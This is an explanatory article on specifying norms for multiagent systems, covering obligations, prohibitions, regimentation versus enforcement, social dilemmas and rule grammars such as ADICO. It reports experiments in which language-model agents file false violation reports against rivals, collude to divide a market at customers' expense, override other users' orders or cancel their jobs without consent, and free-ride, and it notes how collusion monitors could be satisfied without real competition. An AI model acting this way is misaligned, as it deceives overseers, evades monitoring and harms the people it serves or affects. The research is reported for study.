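# Specifying norms for multiagent systems: obligations, prohibitions, contexts and penalties

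## What a norm is in a system of autonomous agents

A multiagent system is a set of programs, called agents, that act in a shared environment and affect each other's results. They may be robots in a warehouse, bidders in an electronic market, or language models that post and negotiate for their owners. Usually several people write and own the agents, so no single programmer can settle every clash in advance. To address this, computer scientists have borrowed the idea of a norm from human society. A norm is an explicit rule that specifies what an agent must or must not do, in which circumstances, and the penalty for breaking it. Research on norms draws on law, sociology, game theory, and deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission.

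### Agents, runs and utility

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in an environment it shares with others. A state is a description of that environment at one moment, including everything relevant to the agents. An action is something an agent can do in a state, and since agents usually act at the same time, the next state depends on what all of them do. A run is the resulting sequence, which starts with a state and alternates between states and the agents' actions in them. Utility is a number that represents how good a run is for one agent, by that agent's own measure. A self-interested agent chooses whatever gives it the highest utility, regardless of the effect on others.

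Suppose that ten delivery robots share a corridor, and that arrows on the floor mark it as one-way. At each step a robot can drive with the arrows, drive against them or wait. A robot that drives the wrong way saves 4 units by avoiding a detour, but each of the nine others loses 1 unit because it has to slow down and pull aside. The units might be minutes of delivery time, as long as they are the same for every robot. The state records where the robots are and what they carry, a run is a stretch of traffic, and each robot's utility counts only its own savings and delays. The norm is that a robot in the corridor must not drive against the arrows, and that it receives a penalty if the building's operator catches it doing so. The penalty is there because a self-interested robot would otherwise gain 4 units by ignoring the arrows.

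The same vocabulary fits agents built on language models. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulate groups of 16 to 64 such agents that write marketing posts. In each round, an agent's observation is its own last result and the most popular posts, its action is a new post, and its reward is the number of votes that post gets from 64 simulated users. The norms are sentences in the agent's instructions, such as a ban on deceptive claims about a product, but the simulation does not prevent an agent from making such claims.

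### What sets a norm apart

Here, a norm is an explicit rule that obliges or prohibits something in a given context and that an agent can break. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, give everyday examples for software agents that write code alongside people. An agent must scan its code for security holes before submitting it to the shared project, which is an obligation, and must not submit code that leaks private data, which is a prohibition. Many things that guide or limit an agent's behaviour resemble these rules but are not norms.

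A norm resembles a hard constraint but leaves agents able to violate it. A wall across a corridor makes it impossible for robots to drive the wrong way, whereas a norm leaves wrong-way trips possible and changes what follows from them. This difference matters when specifying a system. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) quote Meyer and Wieringa's 1993 complaint that specifications tended simply to rule out illegal behaviour, and so did not cover what should happen when it occurred anyway. Boella and colleagues therefore class norms as soft constraints. A norm must also concern something an agent is physically able both to do and not to do, according to the opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a volume edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013). A norm therefore cannot forbid or require an agent to be in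 two places at once.

A goal belongs to the agent that pursues it. The robot's goal is to deliver its parcels, and if it fails, it has failed by its own standard. The rule about the arrows comes from outside and applies whether or not it helps with a delivery. Because goals and norms can conflict, the design by Dam and colleagues keeps them separate, and a component of each agent compares them. For example, a coding agent whose goal would involve storing users' inputs detects the conflict with a privacy rule and drops or revises the goal.

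Conventions are harder to separate from norms, because people state both as rules. "Keep to the right" is a convention that needs no penalty, because once the other robots keep right, a robot that keeps left collides with them head-on. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, defines this kind of stability for two agents. Each agent has a set of strategies, and a utility function assigns it a payoff for every pair of strategies the two might choose. A social law restricts the strategies open to each agent, and a convention is a social law that leaves each agent exactly one. A law is stable if neither agent can raise its guaranteed payoff by breaking the law while the other keeps to it. Some conventions are stable and others are not. Tennenholtz also shows that some encounters have no stable social law at all, and an outside penalty is useful in cases like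 these. The corridor rule resembles "keep right" only in its wording, because a robot that breaks it while the other nine obey comes out 4 units ahead.

Some regularities arise without anyone writing them down. If the robots all recharge at noon because each has learned that the sockets are free then, an observer can describe the pattern as a rule, but a robot that recharges at one o'clock violates nothing. Many researchers would still call such a pattern a norm, at least once the agents expect it of each other. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes an "emergent approach" in which norms arise from repeated interaction and imitation, and enforcement is informal and spread among the agents. It warns that such systems can become entrenched and shut out agents that do not conform. The narrower definition, which requires an explicit rule, excludes these cases but makes it clear what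 the rule was when an agent broke it. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, expect that even norms that emerge informally will need to be stated explicitly once a community grows more complex and admits strangers, who have no other way to learn them.

### Regimentation and enforcement

An institution is the person or program that issues norms, monitors behaviour and imposes penalties. It can make a rule effective by regimentation (making the forbidden act impossible) or by enforcement (leaving the act possible but penalising the violations it detects). Strictly, a perfectly regimented rule is no longer a norm, since no agent can break it.

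In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues designed a programming language that handles both enforcement and regimentation. Their example program has one passenger at a railway station, who starts outside the platform with no ticket and can enter the platform, buy a ticket or board a train. One rule makes being on the platform without a ticket a violation, and another attaches a fine of 10 euros to that violation. This is enforcement, because the passenger can still enter the platform but is fined for it. The program gives being on the train without a ticket a special mark, and the language blocks any action that would produce a state with that mark. This is regimentation, because the passenger cannot board without a ticket. In the corridor, regimentation could be a one-way gate or motor software that rejects the command to drive against the arrows.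 Enforcement could be a camera at each end and a charge to the robot's account.

With regimentation, the nine other robots never lose their 1 unit, and nobody has to watch the corridor. But Dastani and colleagues write that it "drastically decreases agent autonomy". This matters in practice because whoever writes a rule cannot foresee every case. If a shelf falls across the exit, the robot should back out against the arrows, but a gate would trap it. Under enforcement, the robot can back out, and the operator can decide afterwards whether to penalize it. Boella and colleagues made a similar argument in 2008, warning against the tendency to build every norm into the system, because complying with a rule sometimes does the system no good in circumstances that nobody designed for.

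Regimentation also suits prohibitions much better than obligations. A barrier can stop an agent from doing something, but to guarantee that the agent does something, the institution would have to take over its decisions, leaving it hardly autonomous. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that institutions must mostly support obligations with incentives; for example, a buyer pays because the seller will otherwise send nothing. Their volume also points out that a determined traveller can break through a metro barrier, the textbook example of a rule that can't be violated. Outside a simulation, regimentation usually just makes violation difficult, and how difficult depends on how many workarounds the designer anticipated.

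Enforcement leaves the institution to detect the violation, trace it to the right agent and make sure the penalty takes effect, and by then the harm has already happened. In the station program, Dastani and colleagues avoid these difficulties by assuming that the system observes every action and imposes the fine automatically. Real monitoring is less reliable, and agents can exploit it. In the simulations by Ye and Steinhardt, agents report violations, and in the simplest version any report removes the accused agent from the competition, after which it earns nothing. Half of the agents were models with a tendency to misbehave, and these filed false reports against rivals. In two of the three simulated environments, the mechanism removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as the others. An institution that relies on reports therefore also has to judge whether they are true.

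Whether to use regimentation or enforcement depends partly on what there is to inspect. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) contrasts automated checks of building regulations, which examine a design once before construction, with the continuous checks needed for agents that make decisions in the finished building every day. It concludes that the choice between regimentation and enforcement becomes a decision about the architecture of the system. This seems right for the corridor as well, because the operator has to install either the gate or the cameras.

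### From social laws to rules that agents can break

The formal study of such rules began with agents that always obey. In the early 1990s, members of Stanford's computer science department planned to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, each with its own programmer. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, use that project to argue for a social law, a set of restrictions that the designers fix beforehand and that every programmer respects and can rely on the others to respect. A social law is a compromise between central and fully independent programming. One programmer cannot write code for all the robots, particularly when robots come and go. But if everyone programs freely and the robots negotiate whenever they meet, they may have to negotiate at every step.

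Shoham and Tennenholtz test the idea on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, where two robots collide if they occupy the same point. Their first traffic law sends every robot along one fixed snaking path through the whole grid. This prevents collisions, but a trip may take on the order of *n*² steps. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot may need nearly 10,000 steps to reach the point next to it. Their second law lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the first, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions, and adds rules for junctions and for the blocks between the streets. It requires that robots can see one step around them and that the grid is large relative to the number of robots. A trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid then takes about *t* + 2*n* steps. On the 100 by 100 grid, a 100-step trip would take roughly 300 steps, far fewer than the worst case under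 the first law.

A stricter law makes the other robots more predictable but leaves each robot fewer ways to reach its destination, and a good law has to balance the two. In their general model, Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if every agent can still get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. They prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case, although designers need to do it only once.

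The model assumes that agents obey. A social law in it is a list of actions, each paired with the condition under which it is forbidden, and a forbidden action leads to no next state. The model therefore contains no run in which an agent travels the wrong way. The field later called this kind of enforcement regimentation. In their conclusion, Shoham and Tennenholtz asked of the agents' obedience, "what happens if some don't?" Three years later Tennenholtz gave a reason to expect that some would not. When each agent has a different designer, a law that is good for the whole system may be irrational for one of the agents to follow.

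Around 2000, researchers began to build electronic institutions, platforms that admit outside agents to an activity such as an auction and hold them to its rules. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues object that these platforms mostly worked by constraining what agents could do, which severely reduced the agents' autonomy. On AMELI, one of the best known platforms, an agent could not violate a norm at all.

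The definition of a normative multiagent system has allowed for disobedience since a 2005 symposium in Hatfield, England. In the wording Boella and colleagues published a year later, agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms", and the system specifies how far agents may change them. Participants at a second workshop in 2007 agreed on a definition that includes mechanisms to communicate, create, modify and enforce norms, and to detect when agents violate or fulfil them. In 2008, Boella and colleagues described five levels of development. They placed the social laws of the 1990s on the lowest level, where the designer imposes the norms and the system applies them automatically. Explicit statements of norms came on the second level, and agents that add and remove norms came on the third.

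Language models have since changed the form of the rules more than the problem. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts older systems, whose norms were logical formulas that a program could process directly, with agents that receive their norms as plain sentences. It also suggests that enforcement now happens largely in advance, since training has already inclined the model against harmful or uncooperative output. Training does change how likely an agent is to comply, but the agent can still break the norms. Ye and Steinhardt tested models that had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code, material unrelated to the simulated tasks. Although told to follow the norms, these models broke them substantially more often than counterparts trained on good advice and secure code. The question that Shoham and Tennenholtz left open therefore applies to these agents too.

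## Why self-interested agents need rules with consequences

The case for attaching penalties to rules rests on an argument about self-interest:

1. Each agent chooses whatever gives it the highest return by its own measure.
2. Some acts benefit the agent that performs them but cost the other agents more in total.
3. No agent can put this right by holding back on its own.
4. Announcing a rule against such an act does not change what the act pays.
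5. So the rule will change behaviour only if breaking it has a consequence for the violator.

Each of the four premises is open to a serious objection, and recent experiments with language models bear on all of them.

### The corridor as a social dilemma

In the corridor, a robot's score depends on its own choice and on how many of the other nine robots drive the wrong way. If *k* of them do, a robot that obeys the arrows scores −*k*, and one that ignores them scores 4 − *k*.

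| Other robots driving the wrong way | Result if this robot obeys | Result if this robot violates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 9 | −9 | −5 |

Violating is 4 units better in every row, so it is the better choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant choice. But if all ten robots violate, each saves 4 units and loses 9, ending at 4 − 9 = −5 instead of the 0 it would have if they all obeyed. Every violation lowers the group's total by 5, because the violator gains 4 and the nine others lose 9 in total.

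A single robot cannot fix this. If all ten are violating and one goes back to obeying, its result drops from −5 to −9, while the other nine gain 1 unit each. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call this a social dilemma, in which selfish agents do better than agents in the same group that act for the common good, but groups that act for the common good do better than selfish groups. Their example is a village with unrestricted access to a forest. Villagers profit from each extra tree they cut, but the forest degrades if they all log freely.

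Painting arrows on the floor doesn't change any of the numbers in the table. If the operator charged agents more than 4 units for every wrong-way trip, obeying would be the better choice in every row. The charge would have to be larger if the operator failed to detect some of those trips.

### Agents that care about others

The first premise is about design, and designers could choose differently. Suppose a robot counts each unit another robot loses as a loss of *w* units of its own. Driving the wrong way is then worth 4 − 9*w* to it, which is negative once *w* exceeds 4/9. Giving other robots' losses a little less than half the weight of its own is therefore enough to remove its incentive to drive the wrong way.

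Some language models behave as if they had such a weight, without any instruction to cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game, seven agents to a game. In each round, agents chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. Each agent also received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. If all seven agents chose the same group, each contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, although it was worth 1.6 to the group. The prompts explained the rules but set no goal.

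Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in the earlier experiment on which the design was based. None of the four older models without special reasoning training produced any free riders, which the study defined as agents contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Agents running on these models rarely punished each other and mostly gave rewards. Since most of them had joined the group with sanctions, the possibility of punishment may have helped prevent free-riding. But agents running on GPT-4o-mini chose the group without sanctions about 41% of the time and still never free-rode.

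Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse. Agents running on o1-mini contributed 5.39 tokens on average and free-rode 69% of the time. One agent's explanation was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because nobody could enforce cooperation. At its low and medium settings, though, o3-mini mostly gave a fixed, middling amount.

In more recent tests, the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models has largely disappeared. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, each played once. The newer models nearly always chose the selfish action, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Every model had been told to maximise its own points, so the result shows that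 the models can competently follow a selfish instruction, but not how they would act without one. Their competence matters more for rule-making, because an agent's owner can give it the same instruction.

In simulations, selfish agents can displace cooperative ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for 20-round games, with instructions to be either collective-minded or selfish. The instructions worked; in a public goods game, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5's collective strategies cooperated in 68% of the situations tested and its selfish ones in 8%. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of peers who earned more. When the agents played in groups of 64, only 9% to 19% of users kept the collective instruction across the three games, and total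 welfare fell to between 4% and 23% of the attainable range.

Groups of four did better. In two of the three games, 40% and 56% of users stayed collective, and welfare reached 65% and 91%. The likely reason is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance, which almost never happens among 64 agents, and these groups earn enough for others to imitate them.

If one company owns all ten delivery robots, it can set *w* above 4/9 for all of them. If the robots have ten different owners, each owner can gain 4 units by setting its own robot's *w* to zero, so the owners face the dilemma that the robots faced before. Training agents to care about others is therefore a good solution in a closed system but unreliable where anybody can bring an agent.

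### Problems that need only a convention

The second premise does not hold for every failure between agents. Sometimes nobody gains from the bad outcome, and the agents just need a way to avoid making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record of past results and had eight jobs to complete by choosing among shared resources. No penalties were involved. When each agent in a group also saw a different number, the average count of completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.25 with OpenAI's Sol model and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving everyone in a group the same number brought no such gain. One particular resource received nearly the same share of requests whether the numbers were common or individual, so the benefit came from how the choices were spread within each group. The numbers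 did not help a third model, Haiku, which made the same choice in every condition.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied more realistic cases. It compared a coordinator, one agent that serves several people, with a team in which each person has their own agent. The 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for merging code before a release. In all four environments, the teams got worse group results than the coordinator. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

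Much of the failure behind these numbers had causes other than a tragedy of the commons. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, and an agent that never acts isn't taking more than its share. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models interfered with others, stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A rule against interference might be fair to the users whose jobs disappeared, but it could lower the group's total.

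The remedies that worked were mostly organisational. With the computing budget, adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value raised the Claude teams' performance above the coordinator's in groups of four and eight. At the clinic, written instructions alone raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. Paliskara and colleagues told agents not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. These instructions did not require any agent to give up something its own patient wanted, which probably explains why they worked without penalties.

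The group orders were harder. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent overrode another user's request, for instance by removing a dish the user had asked for. House rules against overriding others and checking out early improved results, but the overrides continued. Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages helped more. With this block, agents honoured the request in 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. This approach, called regimentation, suits this case because many agents had placed the order before the relevant message reached them.

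The premise can also fail because the harm is too small. *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis, 2008) simulates a park in which an agent gains 0.5 points by littering and loses 0.5 by not littering. Each act of littering also takes 1/*N* points from each of the *N* agents. The norm took hold when 25% or 50% of the non-litterers were willing to punish, provided that punishers lost little by punishing, and collapsed when only 10% were willing. But the norm brings no overall benefit on these payoffs, even before counting the points lost through punishment. Littering gains an agent 1 point compared with not littering, and takes 1 point in total from the society. If everyone litters, each agent averages −0.5, the same as in a clean park. In the corridor example, the comparison is 4 against 9, so a rule is worth having.

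### Repeated encounters

The table for the corridor describes a single trip, but delivery robots meet every day. Suppose that every robot obeys until one of them drives the wrong way, and that from the next trip onwards they all do. A violator then gains 4 units once and loses 5 on every later trip. If *δ* is the chance that another trip follows each one, the expected number of later trips is *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Violating does not pay as long as

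5*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4,

which holds when *δ* is at least 4/9. In a working building the chance of another trip is far higher than that, so self-interested robots could restrain themselves without any institution.

This defeats the third premise in its simple form, since each robot's restraint now affects what the others do later. It weakens the conclusion less, because a violator still faces a consequence when the other robots stop obeying. That consequence is clumsy because all ten robots lose 5 units on every trip after a single wrong turn, even if the robot was only backing out to avoid a fallen shelf.

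The bad outcome can also persist when the game is repeated. If the other nine robots violate on every trip, the tenth still does best by violating. In their 2023 paper, Willis and colleagues point out that an endlessly repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and that players may disagree about which to settle on. If the robots know which trip is the last, cooperation can unravel. Nobody can punish a violation on the last trip, so all of them violate then, which removes the reason to obey on the trip before, and so on back to the first trip.

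Tewolde and colleagues measured how much language models cooperate under repetition and other arrangements. On their scale, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 the result when everyone cooperates. The second column of figures comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Arrangement | Average result | After switching to higher earners |
|---|---|---|
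| Game played once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Repeated with changing partners, who see each other's recent record | 0.32 | not measured |
| The same, with the records of past partners as well | 0.23 | not measured |
| Optional mediator that plays on behalf of those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

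Language models can evidently sustain cooperation through repetition, and none of these arrangements involves an authority that fines anyone. But the result drops by almost half or more when partners change, even though the agents can look up each other's past behaviour. Partners normally change in an open system, because agents come and go. The last column also helps explain the takeover by selfish agents in groups of 64. Imitating high earners strengthens whatever behaviour the incentives favour, so it destroys cooperation in the unmodified games and makes it complete once the arrangement makes cooperation profitable.

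*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment called GovSim, in which language-model agents repeatedly drew on a shared resource (a fishery, a pasture or an environment they could pollute). Only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and most failures came from an inability to reason about long-term consequences. The threat of a collapse many rounds away cannot deter an agent that does not foresee it, but a fine in the same round might.

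Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, extended the fishery version. Five agents fished a lake for up to 12 rounds, each needing 7 units of fish a round to survive. In the easiest setting, the lake could sustain a catch of 50 units a round, although the agents needed only 35. When the agents could talk but not make binding laws, the community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs. When they could also write and vote on laws that software carried out, this happened in 75.0% of runs. These laws could limit catches and impose penalties. The difference is suggestive but not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

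In the harder settings, the lake's capacity shrank until supply barely covered the agents' needs or fell short of them. At most 5% of these runs succeeded, with or without laws. Without penalties, the agents in this experiment almost never succeeded when restraint meant going hungry, compared with about half the time when it required little sacrifice.

### Payments instead of penalties

The nine robots that lose 9 units to a wrong-way trip would be better off paying the tenth robot 4 units not to make it. Suppose each robot pays every other robot slightly more than 4/9 of a unit for each trip on which the recipient obeys the rule. If all of them obey, the payments cancel out. A robot that breaks the rule gains 4 units but loses slightly more than 4 in payments, so it does better by obeying. No robot is fined, but losing the payments has the same effect on its decision as a fine would.

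Willis and colleagues propose a simpler agreement in their 2023 paper, in which agents commit once, before the game, to hand over fixed shares of their future rewards to each other. Suppose that each robot keeps a share *s* of its own result and divides the rest equally among the other nine. A violator keeps 4*s* of its gain. Each of the nine others is 1 unit worse off and passes on (1 − *s*)/9 of that loss, which adds up to 1 − *s*. Violating therefore changes the violator's final result by

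4*s* − (1 − *s*) = 5*s* − 1.

This is negative only if *s* is below one fifth, so each robot would have to give away more than 80% of its result. Willis and colleagues find that how much agents must share depends on how they affect one another. In some dilemmas the amount does not grow with the number of participants, while in others a large group must share almost everything. The corridor is a demanding case because its ten robots all affect each other equally.

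Contracts with payments achieved the best average result in the experiments on language models by Tewolde and colleagues, but those contracts were binding. The players proposed, voted on and accepted them, and the game then applied the payments automatically. Tewolde and colleagues also cite a 2005 theoretical result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the corridor, every robot would like the others to pay for good behaviour while it keeps its own money. An obligation to pay is itself a norm that a self-interested agent would rather break, so somebody still has to enforce it. Payments also work only if the agents have something to transfer that the others value.

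### A written prohibition and an enforced one

The fourth premise is correct as arithmetic, but language models might obey a written rule even when doing so leaves them worse off, because their training rewards following instructions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated Cournot market. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and each product's price fell as the firms' combined output of it rose. The firms could not message each other, but they saw prices, quantities and profits from up to 30 past rounds and kept notes on their strategy.

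The danger in such a market is that the firms may divide it between them, because each earns more that way than by competing. The experiment set out to replicate a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity, and each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. By standard calculations, firms that compete independently each earn about 1,444 a round. If each sells only the product it makes more cheaply, each earns 1,800. The two firms together gain about 711, and their customers lose about 889 through higher prices and smaller quantities. Dividing the market therefore fits the second premise, with customers as the losers.

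This case is also awkward for the defence of repeated play, because repetition can sustain restraint that harms outsiders as easily as restraint that helps everyone. Either firm could earn 200 more in a single round by entering the other's product market, but the prospect that the other will respond deters it. The same mechanism could keep robots out of the corridor.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms' instructions contained no rule. In the second, they included a fixed notice that prohibited coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that decisions might be monitored. Nothing happened to firms that ignored it. In the third, a program checked the market in every round for signs of collusion, such as firms changing their quantities in step or one firm dominating a product. A second program then applied a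 fixed ladder of sanctions:

- A warning was a public notice with no charge.
- A fine took 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, depending on its record, with a minimum of $200.
- A suspension stopped all production for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Firms could also work their way back. Two consecutive clean rounds earned a credit, which lowered the level of a fine by one step.

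The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition. The researchers graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe). The tier depended on concentration and specialisation, each compared with what independent competition would produce. Concentration is high when one firm dominates a product, and specialisation is high when a firm puts most of its output into one product.

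| | No rule | Written prohibition | Prohibition with monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made little difference on average, and its effect varied by model. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. With monitoring and sanctions, the mean tier fell in all six pairings. At least one sanction or other enforcement action occurred in 81 of the 90 runs. In total, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it refused 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. It also granted 30 credits, of which firms used 24. The firms received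 nearly five fines per run, so they were evidently not deterred from the start, and many kept offending after their first fines.

This is good evidence that a rule backed by status notices and fines works better than a sentence in a prompt, but weaker evidence about the effect of fines in particular. Firms in the third condition also received a new notice every round, listing their own status, the other firm's status and the penalties they risked. The notice included advice to diversify across products, which is close to a direct instruction on how to lower their collusion tier. The fixed notice in the second condition prohibited dividing the market but also included an instruction to choose the quantities that maximised the firm's own profit. A fourth condition, with the status notices but no fines, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the fines.

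The other difficulty is that the researchers graded the outcome on the same two measures the monitoring program used, concentration and specialisation, and firms could satisfy both without competing. Suppose, using the numbers from the 2024 study, that each firm makes 30 units of each product. Neither firm specialises or dominates, so the run would count as tier 0. But total output would be as low, and prices as high, as when the firms divide the market completely. Each firm would earn 1,500 a round, more than the 1,444 from independent competition. Mean total profit did fall by 16% between the first condition and the third, which suggests that some of the competition was real. However, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the fines, so we cannot tell from the profit figures how much customers gained.

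## The parts of a norm and the notations that record them

The written notice in the Cournot experiment lacked a penalty, which is one of six parts that a norm can have. Suppose that the corridor's operator sets the fine at 5 units, slightly more than the 4 that a wrong-way trip saves. The norm then has these parts:

| Part | In the corridor | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Every delivery robot | Whether a cleaning robot has to obey too |
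| Obligation or prohibition | Prohibition | Whether robots have to do the act or avoid it |
| Target | Driving against the arrows | Which act or state the rule is about |
| Context | While the robot is in the corridor | Whether the rule applies elsewhere, or when a fallen shelf blocks the exit |
| Deadline or end | Until the robot leaves the corridor | When an unfulfilled obligation becomes a violation, or when a prohibition stops |
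| Penalty | 5 units | What a violator loses |

An obligation needs a deadline more than a prohibition does. If a rule requires a robot to return a borrowed battery but sets no date, the robot never breaks the rule, because it could always return the battery tomorrow. A prohibition with no end date stays in force. A rule without a penalty can still make clear what counts as a violation.

Researchers often leave out the parts of a norm that their question doesn't require. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, wanted a newcomer to work out a society's norms by watching other agents. They record only the modality (obligation or prohibition), the context and the target, as in a ban on passing through London while travelling. They can omit the penalty because a newcomer that watches obedient agents never sees one. But without it, an agent could not use the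 record to decide whether passing through London was worth the fine.

*KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017) leaves out the deadline and the penalty but adds the party to whom an agent is accountable. In one example, a physician is committed to a hospital to operate on patients in an emergency. The record shows who can complain if the physician fails to operate, but not how long the physician may take.

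### A grammar for written rules

The most common format for describing norms, according to Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, comes from political science. In 1995, Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, divided the statements that govern human groups into five components, known as ADICO. The corridor norm fills them as follows:

- Attributes (whom the statement covers): a delivery robot
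- Deontic (must, must not or may): must not
- Aim (the action or outcome): drive against the arrows
- Conditions (when and where): in the corridor
- Or else (the consequence of a detected breach): the operator charges the robot 5 units

ADICO has no separate component for a deadline, so it has to go into the conditions or the aim. In a revised version of the article, Ostrom (2005) supplies defaults for two components. A statement without attributes covers every member of the group, and one without conditions applies at all times and in all places under the rule. A sign reading "Do not drive against the arrows" would therefore bind both the cleaning robot and a delivery robot trapped behind a fallen shelf, though the sign's author may not have intended this.

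The aim can be an outcome instead of an action. One of Ostrom's examples forbids villagers from letting their animals trample the irrigation channels, but lets them choose how to prevent it. A corridor rule of this kind might forbid a robot from making others pull aside. It would target the harm directly and allow wrong-way trips through an empty corridor, but the operator would have to work out which robot had caused each delay.

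Ostrom sets three requirements for an "or else". The group must have decided on the consequence collectively, through whatever procedure it uses for such decisions. Another rule or norm must back the threat by changing what somebody may or must do after a breach. Somebody must also have the task of monitoring. For "or else 5 units" painted under the arrows to qualify, the operator would need permission to take money from a robot's account, which it normally may not do, and somebody would have to watch the corridor.

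In this grammar, a statement with all five components is a rule, and one without an "or else" is a norm. A statement that lacks both an "or else" and a deontic is a shared strategy, such as "the person who placed the call rings back if the line drops". Computer scientists usually call both rules and norms "norms", as the sections above do. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the grammar's terms, and describe their system of monitoring and sanctions as turning norms into rules by adding the "or else".

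*The Grammar of Institutions: The Challenge to Distinguish Between Norms and Rules* (2008) raises an objection to this classification. People can nearly always expect some consequence when they break a norm, even an unwritten one, and they often don't know the consequences of breaking a formal rule. This is a serious problem for classifying human customs. It matters less for a designed system, where a program can check whether the field has an entry, though the agents may still not know about it.

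An "or else" also tends to need its own norm. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) presents a programming language that keeps sanctions separate from the norms they support. In its example, a sanction against one agent, Alice, obliges another, Bob, to fine her 200 within two seconds. Bob could ignore that obligation, so it may need a penalty too. Winikoff and colleagues point out that this chain of penalties ends once somebody can force the punishment on the violator. In the corridor, it ends at the first step if the operator can deduct 5 units from a robot's account without the robot's cooperation.

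### Records that a program can check

ADICO divides a rule into fields, but the fields contain ordinary words that somebody has to interpret. Other notations replace the words with sets of states, named actions or logical formulas that a program can evaluate.

Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, build norms from states. A state here is a description of one agent, such as its lane and direction. A norm is a tuple, or ordered list, ⟨*δ*, *X*, *E*, *σ*⟩:

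- *δ* is the modality, either obligation or prohibition.
- *X* is the context, the set of states in which the norm applies.
- *E* is the target, a set of states within *X* that the norm obliges or prohibits.
- *σ* is the sanction, a pair ⟨*ρ*, *φ*⟩. The function *ρ* gives the penalty for a violation in each state, and *φ* gives the state into which the institution then forces the agent.

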